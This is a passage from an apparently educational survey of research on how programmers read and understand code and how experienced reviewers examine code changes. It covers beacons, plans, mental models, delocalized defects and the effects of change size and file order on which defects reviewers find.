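In `warmest`, the beacon leads the reader to the right plan but not to the flaw in it. A false beacon suggests a plan that isn't there. For example, a swap inside a loop suggests sorting, but the function may be shuffling a pack of cards. Names are especially risky, because a programmer can change what a function does and forget to change its name. Because beacons can mislead, it is important to know whether those in AI-written code are reliable.

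Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, tested several kinds of misleading code. They asked 162 people to predict the exact output of ten short Python programs. The participants had programmed for about seven years on average, but had used Python for only two. One of the programs was essentially this:

```
def add_1(num):
    num = num + 1

def twice(num):
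    num = num * 2

added = 4
add_1(added)
twice(added)
add_1(added)
twice(added)
print(added)
```

The program prints 4, although the names suggest that `added` goes from 4 to 5, 10, 11 and finally 22. Each function changes only its own variable, `num`, and never passes the result back. The code also breaks the rule against useless code, since the four calls have no effect. Around half of the participants got it wrong, although people with more Python experience were less likely to answer 22.

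In another program, experience made a particular mistake more likely. The program made two shorter lists by picking out the numbers within certain limits from two longer ones. It then printed the numbers common to the two *original* lists, which were 8, 9 and 0. But 22% of participants answered with just 8, the only number common to the two *shorter* lists. One participant said that using the shorter lists had seemed like the next logical step. Hansen and colleagues suggest that programmers may follow another rule of discourse, that later calculations build on earlier ones. More experienced programmers would have had longer to learn to rely on it.

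Experience also slowed people down when a program used the plus sign first to add numbers and then to join text. Real programs tend to use an operator the same way several times in a row, so experienced readers may have expected the pattern to continue. But experience helped when a program defined its functions in an unusual order, perhaps because programmers often see such ordering in real code. Hansen and colleagues conclude that experience is useful when it has given people a reason to watch for a particular problem, and can otherwise be harmful.

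In a three-line program, the last line was inside a loop that ran four times. When the researchers put two blank lines above it, the proportion of people who thought it was outside the loop rose from 15% to 59%. They found no significant effect of experience on this mistake.

One result counts against the idea that experts usually overlook an unusual starting value. Hansen and colleagues wrote a program that multiplied some numbers together and added them up, and made versions with the wrong starting values. They expected these versions to catch out experienced programmers, but they didn't. People scored lowest on the correct version, probably because its multiplication was harder. The task may explain why the wrong values didn't catch experts out, since people who have to give the exact output must look at every value. A reviewer who only wants to know whether a function looks right can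 stop much sooner.

Overall, people with more Python experience did better. Each additional year raised the odds of a perfect answer by about 9%. This result is less dramatic than Soloway and Ehrlich's, in which experts lost their whole advantage when code broke the rules. But the two experiments used different tasks, and 94 of the 162 participants in the Python study had used the language for a year or less, so few had long experience with it.

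### Are plans tied to a language?

Soloway and Ehrlich thought plans were independent of any particular language or problem. The psychologists David Gilmore and Thomas Green objected that plans may reflect particular languages and how people learn them. On this view, a plan such as the running total might be a habit of people who had learned Pascal, the language used in much of this research, rather than a basic unit of programming knowledge. Experts would then lose much of their ability to recognise code when they moved to a language whose programmers had different habits.

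Soloway's own group had found that programmers more often wrote correct programs in a modified version of Pascal that let them read a value and then process it. A standard Pascal loop often requires them to read the first value before the loop, then process each value and read the next one inside it. That order doesn't match everyday life, where people get hold of a thing before they do something with it, and Davies reports that the mismatch was a major source of bugs.

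This result also suggests a reply to Gilmore and Green. The programmers seemed to prefer reading before processing whichever language they used, so the general strategy may not depend on the language, even if the code that carries it out does. The model described by von Mayrhauser and Vans makes the same distinction. Its strategic and tactical plans describe how to solve a problem in any language, such as "keep the highest value so far", while its implementation plans contain actual code, such as the Python line `for t in temperatures:`.

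*An Analysis of Novice Programmers Learning a Second Language* (Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 1992) studied novices who already knew some Pascal. Scholtz and Wiedenbeck could predict what the learners would find difficult from the differences between the plans used in the two languages. They took this as support for the theory of plans, since it suggests that people bring their old plans to a new language and run into trouble where those plans don't fit. When the new language was very different from Pascal, learners tended to do better if they built a new plan from the bottom up instead of retrieving an old one.

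Davies accepts part of the objection. He studied whether experience in designing software affects how programmers notice and use cues to plans, and compared how people write programs in Pascal and BASIC. He concluded that a language's notation helps to shape programmers' strategies. He also argued that in the later stages of learning, experts reorganise the plans they already have as well as adding new ones. If he is right, someone could have seen many plans and still not use them as an expert does.

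Castro, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2017), in *The Impact of a Single Lecture on Program Plans in First-Year CS*, observe that the plans students use and prefer depend on their programming language and on the solutions they have seen before. People can see a solution without having written it, so they may well learn some plans by reading. But these students were also writing programs in introductory courses, so the finding may not apply to people who mostly read code.

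## Bottom-up reading and the mental model of a program

A reader who doesn't recognise a plan has to read the code bottom-up, starting with individual statements and combining them into larger meanings, as Shneiderman and Mayer describe. Professionals seem to do this more than Brooks's theory of hypotheses and beacons suggests, at least when the code is new to them.

### A program that averages orders

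Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Nancy Pennington. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, uses the example of a 15-line program in COBOL, a business language that resembles English. It processes a list of clients and the quantity each one ordered in a month. In plain steps, the program does this:

1. Set three numbers to zero: the count of clients, the total quantity ordered, and the count of clients who ordered nothing.
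2. Read the first client's record.
3. Repeat the following until the record is number 999999, which marks the end of the file: add 1 to the count of clients, add this client's quantity to the total, add 1 to the count of clients who ordered nothing if the quantity is zero, and read the next record.
4. Subtract the clients who ordered nothing from all clients, to get the number of ordering clients.
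5. Divide the total by the number of clients.
6. Divide the total by the number of ordering clients.
7. Print the average for ordering clients.

Suppose three clients order 4, 0 and 6 items. Tracing the loop gives these values:

| After the client who ordered | Clients | Total | Clients who ordered nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The average over all three clients is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.33. The program prints only the average over the two clients who placed orders, which is 10 ÷ 2, or 5.

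Now suppose none of the three clients orders anything. The total is 0 and the number of ordering clients is 3 − 3 = 0, so step 6 tries to divide by zero. If the file contains no clients, the division by zero happens one step earlier. A reader who sees the counting, adding and dividing and concludes that the program computes an average is right, but can easily miss this problem. To find it, the reader has to ask whether the divisor can ever be zero and trace it back into the loop.

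### Four views of one program

Pennington distinguishes four kinds of information a reader can extract from the same text. She draws each kind as a separate diagram, and each diagram makes some relations between the parts obvious and obscures others.

- Goals: the program has to compute two averages and print one of them, and each average requires counting, adding and dividing. This view doesn't show whether the program goes through the list once or several times.
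- Data flow: the number of ordering clients comes from two other counts and is then used in a division. Here it is easy to follow what happens to one piece of data, but harder to see which operations belong to which goal.
- Control flow: the program sets its counts to zero, goes round the loop, and then calculates. This gives the order of events, but someone who wants to know what affects the count of clients has to look for every mention of it.
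- Conditions and actions: if a client's quantity is zero, the program adds 1 to the count of clients who ordered nothing. This shows what follows from a given situation, but not the overall sequence or purpose.

Pennington points out that recipes have the same four aspects. In a recipe for spaghetti carbonara, the goals include making a sauce, and the control flow is the order of the steps. The data flow includes the path of the cheese, which comes out of the refrigerator and goes half to the table and half into the eggs. A condition determines when to heat the bowl.

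The division by zero doesn't appear among the program's goals. To find it, a reader has to trace the data flow from the division back to the two counts, then use the conditions to work out when those counts will be equal. This requires at least two of the views.

### What professionals grasp first

Pennington wanted to know which view of a program dominates a programmer's mental model. If experts organise code by plans, they should grasp data flow and goals most easily. If they organise it by its visible structure (the sequences, loops and if-then choices that keywords mark), they should grasp control flow first.

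She tested 80 professional programmers, half in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, who averaged about ten years' experience. Each studied eight 15-line extracts, spending four and a half minutes on each over three sittings, and answered yes-or-no questions. The examples below reword her questions about the client-orders program more plainly. The error rates are for each kind of question across all eight extracts.

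| Kind of information | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Does the total start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow | Is the last record in the file counted as a client? | 21% |
| Data flow | Does the number of clients affect the average for ordering clients? | 28% |
| Conditions | When the program finishes, will the record number have a known value? | 30% |
| Goals | Will the program compute an average? | 34% |

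Someone guessing would get half of these wrong, so the professionals' grasp of goals was fairly weak. Questions about goals may have been harder than the others, but Pennington also used a measure that avoids this problem. After studying an extract, participants saw lines one at a time and decided whether each had been in it. People recognise an item faster when they have just seen another that they store close to it in memory. If people organise code by control flow, they should store the line that sets the total to zero close to "read the first record", since both are in the opening sequence. If they organise it by plans, they should store that line close to "add this client's quantity to the total", because both are part of a running total.

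Participants responded 105 milliseconds faster on average when the preceding line came from the same control-flow unit. The quarter with the best comprehension scores responded 237 milliseconds faster. Pennington balanced the distance between the lines on the page across the test, so nearness in the text doesn't explain the result. The effect is small compared with a typical response time of 2.7 seconds, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance when she checked whether it would generalise to other lines of code.

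Pennington had expected the opposite result. Her finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts first recognise code by matching it to a mental library of plans, and with Adelson's conclusion that experts by default represent what a program does. But her extracts came from longer programs and had no explanation of their purpose, so readers had little to base a first guess on. She also accepts that plans may matter in later stages of understanding.

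Her next study was more realistic. She invited back the 40 of the 80 with the highest and lowest scores and gave them a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to track the space for cables in buildings. They studied it for 45 minutes, summarised it and answered questions. They then had 30 minutes to modify it, and answered more questions.

After the first 45 minutes, the programmers again knew most about control flow, and almost as much about data flow. In their summaries, 57% of the statements described procedures, 30% data flow and 13% the program's functions. But after the modification, they made the fewest errors on data flow and function, and more on control flow.

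Everyone did the modification task second, so the shift could have come from the extra time, the task, or both. Pennington thinks the task mattered, because the shift was larger among the half of the participants who had to think aloud while working, and they had no more time than the others. If she is right, a person's mental model of a program depends partly on what they have had to do with it, and modifying a program teaches them things that 45 minutes of studying it does not.

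After studying the cable program, even the stronger group got about 40% of the questions wrong, and the weaker group got about 60% wrong. Pennington corrected both figures for guessing. The programmers answered from memory and might have done much better with the code in front of them. She didn't measure their confidence, but her impression was that some greatly overestimated how well they understood the program.

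### Linking the code to the world

To explain the shift, Pennington borrowed an idea from research on how people read prose. Readers of a story remember some of the text and its organisation, but they also build a model of the events it describes. Programmers may likewise form two representations of a program, which von Mayrhauser and Vans call the program model and the situation model.

The program model represents the operations the code carries out, which in the cable program are searching files, merging them and adding up numbers. The situation model represents what the code is about, such as cables that take up space in a building and may not fit. In von Mayrhauser and Vans's example, the instruction `pcboards = pcboards - sold` is a subtraction in the program model and a reduction in the stock of circuit boards by the number sold in the situation model.

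Pennington thinks programmers usually build the program model first, then use the situation model to give the events in it a purpose. Her participants' summaries fit this explanation, since they mostly described the program's procedures in terms of files and calculations, and its purposes in terms of cables and space. She still calls the explanation speculative.

*Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), the final report on the project, compares what the best and worst comprehenders said as they studied the cable program. The best went back and forth between the code and what it represented. After working out a procedure, they translated it into cables and spaces, and if the result made no sense, they returned to the code to find their mistake. When they had an idea about the cables, they checked it against the code.

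The worst comprehenders mostly focused on either the code or the building. Some followed the listing in great detail but rarely asked why the program needed each action. Others drew conclusions about the building from just a variable name or a single instruction, which in a few cases led to "rather fanciful stories". All of these people were experienced professionals, so experience alone can't explain the difference.

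A reviewer of the client-orders program could use the same method. "The number of ordering clients is zero" is an unremarkable fact about a variable, but in the real world it means that nobody bought anything that month, which could easily happen to a new business.

### Goals, code and the links between them

Stanley Letovsky, a computer scientist at Yale, gave a similar account with one extra part in *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987), which draws on recordings of professionals thinking aloud as they tried to understand a program. As von Mayrhauser and Vans describe it, his mental model has three layers. The specification layer contains the program's goals, and the implementation layer contains its data and functions. The extra part is the annotation layer, which connects each goal to the code that achieves it.

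The annotation layer can have gaps. Someone reading the client-orders program may know that one average must leave out inactive clients and have seen a count of clients who ordered nothing, but not yet have connected the two. Letovsky's model includes such gaps, and readers can work on them from either direction, depending on where they expect to learn most.

Readers fill the gaps by making conjectures, which range from wild guesses to near certainties. Letovsky sorted them by the question they answer:

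- Why is this here? The program counts clients who ordered nothing so that it can exclude them from an average.
- How does the program achieve this goal? It finds the end of the file by looking for record 999999.
- What is this? The variable `INACTIVE-CLIENTS` is a counter.

The answer to a "what" or "how" question is usually somewhere in the code, but the answer to a "why" question may not be. For instance, the code in the first example doesn't explain why the price threshold is 100.

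### When one plan is spread over distant lines

Linking goals to code is harder when the code for one goal is in several places. Letovsky and Soloway call such code a delocalized plan in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*. They gave six professionals a 300-line program for managing personnel records and asked them to add a command for restoring a deleted record. The program came with documentation that some participants thought was better than average. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

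One participant used the existing code for deleting a record as a template. It contained a line that added 1 to a variable called `NCHNGE`. According to the documentation, this variable held the number of changes to the database in the current session. He asked himself whether restoring a record was a change, decided that it was, and copied the line.

But the program used `NCHNGE` only to decide, at the end of a session, whether it needed to save the database. Restoring a deleted record undoes a change, so the new code should have subtracted 1. Because it didn't, the program would sometimes save a database that hadn't changed. The line that would have explained this was in another part of the program, and he wasn't looking at it.

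Another line in the deletion code set a variable called `IREC` to zero. `IREC` held the position of the current record, or zero if there was none. Setting it to zero kept the search routine from taking a shortcut that would have reused the deleted record. One experienced reader concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that the program was marking the record as gone, and his new code made the program search the database when it didn't need to. Another participant, who was very confused by the same line, followed the variable forward through the program until he found out what it was for.

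Letovsky and Soloway also found redundant code that nobody had noticed. The program checked that it had room before creating a record, but it also checked for too many records when it loaded the file. It could never save too many, so the second check was unnecessary unless the file came from somewhere else. Readers tend to assume that every line is essential, so programmers keep adding code and seldom remove any.

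These mistakes left unnecessary work or code in the program but didn't make it give a wrong answer. The same process could just as easily produce a serious bug. Letovsky and Soloway think programmers are most likely to trust an unchecked assumption when it is plausible, seems unimportant and would take a lot of effort to check. Modern editors can list every use of a variable quickly, which reduces the effort, but the reader still has to suspect that there is something to look for.

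Letovsky and Soloway recommend that documentation should give a variable's goal as well as its role. The role of `NCHNGE` was to hold the number of changes, and its goal was to determine whether the database needed saving. The participant knew only the role and had to guess why the variable was there. They hadn't yet tested whether better documentation would prevent such mistakes.

### Reading everything or only what seems relevant

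Reading the whole program is one way to avoid missing distant connections. *Mental models and software maintenance* (Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987) identified two strategies from videotapes of experienced programmers extending a personnel database. Programmers using the systematic strategy trace the flow of data through the program to understand how it behaves as a whole before they change it. Those using the as-needed strategy look for the parts they have to change and try to understand little else.

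Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1997) report in *Program Understanding Behavior During Debugging of Large Scale Software* that the systematic readers were more successful at modifying the code. They add that reading systematically is unrealistic for large programs.

Systematic reading may become unrealistic well before a program is large. In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson asked 12 experienced programmers to modify a 636-line program for formatting text, and none of them read it systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of its procedures, which contained less than a third of the code. Nobody read more than about half. They never came across any mention of 24% of the procedures, so they didn't know what they had left out.

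The programmers started with overviews and charts, then used names to decide what to read next. One who had seen a procedure called `putfoot`, which printed the footer, correctly guessed that there would be a `puthead`. Another read `leadbl` as "lead balloon" before working out that it meant "leading blanks". They read the written descriptions mostly when they got stuck, and many said they had had bad experiences with useless documentation.

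Koenemann and Robertson conclude that programmers read mainly from the top down, and work from the bottom up only when code is directly relevant to the task or their hypotheses fail. Their participants knew what they had to change and had informative names and charts to guide them, whereas Pennington's first studied the code with no particular change in mind. The same programmer could therefore read either way under different conditions, even though the two results seem to contradict each other.

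The as-needed readers generally did well, though they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson thought most of these would have become obvious if the participants could have run their modified programs. That is a good argument for as-needed reading when mistakes show up in testing, but a weaker one for mistakes like an unnecessary save, where the program still appears to work.

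### Switching between ways of reading

Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined the competing theories in their integrated model. It includes a top-down process based on the work of Soloway and his colleagues, Pennington's program and situation models, and a store of knowledge that the other three parts draw on. A reader can switch between those three at any time. For example, someone reading unfamiliar statements may notice a swap, suspect a sort, and look for other signs of one. If they find code they don't recognize, they go back to reading statement by statement.

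They use "situation model" slightly differently from Pennington. In their account, knowledge of the subject area, such as how operating systems work, belongs mainly to the top-down process. The situation model sits between that knowledge and the code, and contains descriptions such as "a list linked in both directions". For the client-orders program, "add this quantity to `TOTAL-ORDERS`" would belong to the program model, "a running total" to the situation model, and "how much our active customers buy" to the top-down process.

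To test the model, von Mayrhauser and Vans recorded four professionals thinking aloud as they dealt with bugs in systems of at least 40,000 lines. In sessions of typically two hours, the four switched between levels 562 times in total. They switched most often from the program model to the situation model. This switch usually happens when a programmer connects some lines of code to a description of what the code does.

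Knowledge of the subject seemed to affect where the programmers spent their time. One was an expert in the programming language but new to communication protocols, the field the system belonged to. Only 13% of his activity was at the top level. Another was new to the language but knew the field and the system well. He divided his activity almost equally between the top level and the two lower ones. This is what one would expect if general knowledge of programming and knowledge of a particular program contribute separately.

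The study observed four people, each working on a different problem, so it cannot separate the effects of knowledge from those of individual habits, and von Mayrhauser and Vans present their conclusions as working hypotheses. They also classified everything the programmers said using the levels of their own model, so they were unlikely to discover that a different set of levels would fit better. Tenenberg (1996) re-examines both the two-level mental model and the claim that readers work mainly in one direction, and suggests seeing a program as a hierarchy of virtual machines, in which each layer provides operations for the layer above. The integrated model is also so flexible that it can accommodate almost any sequence of reading, and therefore predicts little about what a given reader will do next.

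### How experts' mental models differ from novices'

In *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) compared the mental models that experts and novices had formed after reading a program, rather than the process of forming them. Twenty professionals and 20 students who had just completed a first course in Pascal spent 15 minutes studying a 135-line program that handled student data and had meaningful names but no comments. The researchers then took the program away and asked 11 questions designed to detect five features that other researchers had associated with good mental models.

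| Feature of the mental model | What participants had to do | Experts' mean score | Novices' mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Match procedures to the procedures they call | 6.0 out of 7 | 3.4 |
| Links between code and goals | Describe what two procedures are for | 5.2 out of 7 | 2.8 |
| Recurring patterns | Label fairly complex pieces of code, such as a sort | 3.7 out of 4 | 1.7 |
| Connections between parts | Give the different names that the same data has in different procedures | 3.6 out of 7 | 1.4 |
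| Grounding in the text | Match variables to the procedures that contain them | 5.6 out of 10 | 1.7 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Each feature also had an easier question about similar material that didn't require the feature, such as listing the procedures' names without saying which called which. The experts did not score significantly higher on these questions, so better memory for the program is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

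The novices did almost as well as the experts at describing the overall goals of the program, averaging 5.5 out of 7 against 6.2. They fell behind when they had to say what particular procedures contributed to those goals. An accurate summary of a program is therefore weak evidence that someone understands it as an expert would. Even the experts could trace, on average, only about half of the data whose names changed between procedures, the sort of connection a delocalized plan depends on.

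Some of the professionals found it odd to study a program without a specific purpose in mind, since they normally read code to find a bug or judge the effect of a change. Fix and colleagues therefore claim only that experts can build such a broad model, not that they always do. The programmers in Koenemann and Robertson's study skipped most of the code, which suggests that experts often don't build one.

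The novices struggled partly because they knew fewer patterns. But they also missed much of what the program plainly showed about which procedures called which and how data passed between them. Fix and colleagues suspect that the novices read in a less useful order and were poor at executing code in their heads. They suggest that teaching could address both problems, though they didn't test this. Students could practise either skill on other people's programs.

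## How experienced reviewers understand a code change

Participants in most comprehension experiments read a whole program or an extract from one, whereas a code reviewer usually reads a change. On most teams the change arrives as a pull request, which has a title, a description and a list of edited files, often with the old and new versions side by side. The reviewer often knows the program already and has to decide whether to accept the change.

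Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten reviewers handle 25 changes from their own queues. They looked for people whom others recommended as great reviewers or who had at least ten years of reviewing experience. In video calls of about an hour, the reviewers thought aloud as they worked and then answered questions. The changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines, and 15 belonged to open-source projects. The reviewers asked for corrections to 11 changes, only commented on nine and approved five.

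This is much closer to professional work than reading a 15-line extract on paper. The study describes how reviewers with a good reputation work, but it does not measure how well they review, because the researchers did not check what the reviewers missed.

### From context to decision

In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer started by finding out what problem the author was trying to solve and how big the solution was likely to be. Reviewers used the change's title and description in 21 reviews, the team's list of reported problems and planned work in 11, and earlier discussion of the change in 10. Some needed less of this information because they had already agreed on a solution with the author.

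Then they inspected the code. They read it, took part in the discussion, and in four reviews tested the change themselves. How they read depended on its size. They mostly read small changes from top to bottom, up to one with six files and 176 changed lines. With larger changes, they tended to use one or both of two other methods:

- Reading by difficulty. Some reviewers got the easy files out of the way so that they could concentrate on the rest. Others began with the core of the change and followed the data and the order of execution from there.
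- Reading in parts. Reviewers took one functional area at a time, or one commit (a step that the author had saved separately), or only the places they had commented on before. The researchers call this "chunking", but here it means dividing up the work, not grouping code in memory. It can cost the reviewer the overall picture, so two reviews ended with a reading of the whole change from top to bottom.

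The 176-line figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only 25 reviews. But the pattern may explain why eye-tracking studies, which tend to use small changes, mostly find linear reading. Slides by Bacchelli (2022) report an earlier study in which reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, but only about 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in order.

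The reviewers found complex logic and parallel processing hard to review, and documentation, tests, renamed items and auto-generated files easy. The 34,520-line change was so large because it included a big auto-generated file. Skimming such a file makes sense if a tool produced it by fixed rules, because any mistake is probably in the rules or the tool's input. Code from a language model is also machine-generated, but not by fixed rules, so reviewers can't make the same assumption about its mistakes.

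Finally, the reviewers submitted their comments and a verdict. They stopped when they had checked what they thought necessary and understood the change as well as they wanted to.

In *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält found a similar sequence. One of them sat beside ten developers at a multinational company during 34 real reviews. About a quarter of what the developers said or did concerned orientation: which change to review, who wrote it and why. The rest was analysis, in which they moved repeatedly between understanding the code, assessing it and deciding what to do next. They rarely returned to orientation once analysis had begun.

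The researchers compare this to how fire commanders make decisions, as described by the psychologist Gary Klein. A commander recognises a type of situation, so he knows what to expect and thinks of a typical response without listing the options and weighing them up. He imagines carrying it out, and if it seems likely to work, he does it. If events don't match his expectations, he looks for more information. One reviewer behaved much like this when some code seemed to register the same activity twice. He expected the database to reject the second entry and make the program crash, so he wanted to know why that didn't happen.

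The comparison is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data and did not test it against other theories. The developers also all worked in one department, and a review's verdict partly reflects a team's customs. About three-quarters of their reviews ended in a positive vote, often with comments attached, because they trusted authors to address them, whereas Wurzel Gonçalves's reviewers approved only a fifth of the changes outright.

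### The expected solution and the ideal one

The Code Review Comprehension Model, by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, extends Letovsky's account of how a reader builds a mental model of code. In the extended version, the reviewer can then compare that mental model with the solution they expected and the one they would consider ideal. Any comments they write become information for the next round of review, and what they learn about the program helps them with later changes.

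Here is a Python version of a Java function from an experiment on code review:

```
# Levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount.
# Level 5 and above get 25%.
def discount(level):
    rate = 0
    if level > 2 and level < 5:
        rate = 0.1
    if level >= 5:
        rate = 0.25
    return rate
```

A reviewer who has read the first comment expects customers at level 2 to get 10%, but they get nothing because the function tests for levels above 2. The code would look reasonable without the comment. A reviewer can notice this mismatch only if they know what this particular program is supposed to do.

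The reviewers in the study based their expectations on descriptions, earlier rounds of review, conversations with the author, and their knowledge of the system and of common practice. One reviewer read a title about counting "lazy loads" (data fetched only when needed). He guessed that the author would count them per request and log the result, and the code did that. Another reviewer said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it".

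Expectations make reviewing faster, but they can also make it too easy to approve bad code. If the author and reviewer agreed on a bad solution beforehand, the code will match what the reviewer expects. Incorrect code can also seem to match if the reviewer checks only its general shape. The function `warmest`, for example, looked right but failed when every temperature was negative.

Comparing code with an ideal solution requires knowledge of alternatives. Even after someone corrected the `>` in the discount function, a reviewer might prefer to keep the levels and rates in a table, so that the shop could change them without touching the logic. A reviewer might also know that another part of the program already calculates discounts. The reviewers based their ideals on programming experience, knowledge of good engineering practice and personal taste, but they didn't always insist on those ideals.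 One accepted a solution he didn't necessarily think was better, because it solved the problem and wouldn't make later work harder.

Someone who had hardly ever written code could get many of the necessary expectations from a good description of the change and a talk with its author. It is less clear where they would get their ideals. According to the study, reviewers used knowledge they had gained as developers by dealing with code and with other developers. That could include writing code, reading it and talking about it.

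One technical lead moved through a change quickly and gave feedback without stopping to think. She attributed her speed to knowing the code well and to checking every change to the project as part of her job. This suggests that reviewing can teach someone a lot about a particular program, but she had also programmed for 17 years and still did so every day.

The researchers borrowed the distinction between expected and ideal from a theory about why people become distressed when they fall short of their own or others' standards. They were therefore looking for such comparisons, and one person did most of the analysis. The researchers also acknowledge that reviewers don't always form either model. Still, the reviewers described both comparisons in their own words, and one said he was wondering what the ideal solution was.

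### Four scopes of review

Reviewers do not always try to understand the whole change. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues distinguish four scopes:

- In a full review, the reviewer understands the change completely.
- In a focused review, they examine certain aspects, such as the overall logic or the areas they know best.
- In a partial review, they read only some sections, sometimes because they stop early.
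- In a shallow review, they understand the change only superficially and rely on other evidence, such as test results or the expertise of the other reviewers.

A reviewer who had read only part of a change explained that "it is impossible to fit [it] into my head". Another said that if a change was really big, he trusted the automated tests to show that it hadn't affected existing behaviour. The biggest changes may therefore get the most superficial reading, even though tests can only catch problems that somebody thought to test for.

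A narrower scope can be reasonable. The same reviewer often sees a change several times and can leave a question open until the final round, or a colleague may understand one part better. Earlier research that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite also found that focused reviews helped people detect defects. But reviewers can approve a change after a review of any of the four scopes, so approval is little evidence of how well they understood the code.

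### What affects whether reviewers find defects

Reviewers tend to find a smaller share of the defects in large changes than in small ones. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 people, mostly professional developers, to review one small and two larger changes to a text editor. The changes contained 3, 9 and 10 defects, most of which the researchers had planted. On average, participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the larger ones.

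Harder defects in the larger changes could explain some of that gap, so the researchers also compared mistakes of the same kind. The small change let users rearrange columns. One function expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but other code passed them in the opposite order. Of the 50 participants, 38 (76%) noticed. Of the 25 participants whose first large change contained a similar swap, only 9 (36%) noticed it. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the larger changes had overloaded people or just made them less willing to try.

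The swapped positions are an example of a delocalized defect, which is impossible or much harder to find without combining information from different places. Each line looks fine by itself. Such defects should put more strain on working memory, so Baum and colleagues measured the working memory of 45 of the participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects, but the correlation was modest (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For other defects it was almost exactly zero. The number of defects people found was more closely related to how long they spent reviewing than to their working memory scores.

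A much larger study seems to contradict the advice to keep changes small. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and checked whether later bug fixes involved the same files. This happened least often for pull requests of around ten files, and more often for very small and very large ones. But this is a loose measure of what reviewers miss, since more than half of the files counted as having a later bug. Very small changes may also be more common in code that is already prone to bugs. The experiment with planted defects is better evidence of what reviewers can find.

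The order of the files, which most review tools list alphabetically, can also affect what reviewers find. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, gave 106 participants a five-file change with one planted defect in the first file and another in the last, and switched the two files for about half of the participants. When the file containing the mistake in the discount function came first, 34 of 56 people found the mistake (61%), compared with 18 of 50 when it came last (36%). The odds of finding it were 64% lower when the file came last, and the effect was still significant after the researchers allowed for experience and other factors.

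The other defect was a missing `break` instruction, which made the program charge British customers twice the correct amount for shipping. People found it slightly more often when its file came first, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Around three-quarters of the participants thought the order of the files had made no difference to them, although on average they had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

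In real projects, reviewers leave fewer comments on files listed later in a change. Fregnan and colleagues found this in 219,476 pull requests, and *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) confirmed it for IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial programming tool. Reviewers may get tired, or, as Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest, they may stop when they think more comments would add little.

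Changing the order of files can prompt more comments. In a test reported in *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments when the tool arranged files by the similarity of their changes. It isn't clear that this improves the code. Rahman and colleagues found that files with more comments were no less likely to be involved in later bug fixes. The comments may still be useful, because reviewers probably comment most on code that is already troublesome. The rate of later bugs differed only slightly with a file's position, from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth. Baum and colleagues tried several orders and found no reliable effect on how quickly people found defects.

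Eye tracking gives some idea of what efficient reviewers do. In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues recorded the eye movements of five graduate students as they looked for one defect in each of six programs of 12 to 23 lines. The students tended to scan the whole program before concentrating on particular parts, and looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. Those who spent less time on this scan tended to take longer to find the defect. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports that a 2012 replication by Bonita Sharif and colleagues had a similar result.

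An early overview may help people decide where to look, much as building context does in a real review. But the programs were tiny, and the students who scanned for longer may simply have been more careful. Neither result shows that telling reviewers to scan for longer would improve their performance.

Checklists help more directly by telling a reviewer what to look for, which an expert might know from experience. In a study reported by Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, Wurzel Gonçalves gave review tasks to 70 people and found that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient.

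### Finding defects and judging design

The experiments by Baum and Fregnan counted only defects that make a program behave incorrectly. Researchers can plant these and agree on whether someone has found them. Baum and colleagues deliberately left out maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change the code later, because people agree less about what it means.

Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of the defects that reviewers found affected future development of the code rather than what it did at the time. A developer in Gullstrand Heander's study, for example, asked whether a layer of the program should connect directly to the database. The program might work either way, but the answer depends on how the rest of it is organised and how it is likely to change.

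A reviewer can notice the wrong discount by comparing the code with its stated purpose, but they need some idea of a better design to judge the database connection. Reviewers in the think-aloud studies made such judgements about design, but researchers didn't score them, and the experiments in which researchers did score reviewers left design out. A reviewer could be good at one of these skills and poor at the other, and there is little evidence on how either combination would arise.

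### Reviewing experience and programming experience

Even for ordinary defects, more experienced reviewers did not clearly do better. Fregnan and colleagues recorded how long their participants had worked as developers, used Java and reviewed code, and how often they had recently programmed and reviewed. None of these measures was associated with significantly higher odds of finding either defect. The only significant result was that participants who had recently reviewed more often had lower odds of finding the missing `break`. With five measures and two defects, this result could well be due to chance.

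Baum and colleagues found some modest correlations with the number of defects people found:

| Measure | All defects | Delocalized defects |
|---|---|---|
| Professional development experience | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Current reviewing practice | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Current programming practice | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Java experience | 0.04 | 0.07 |

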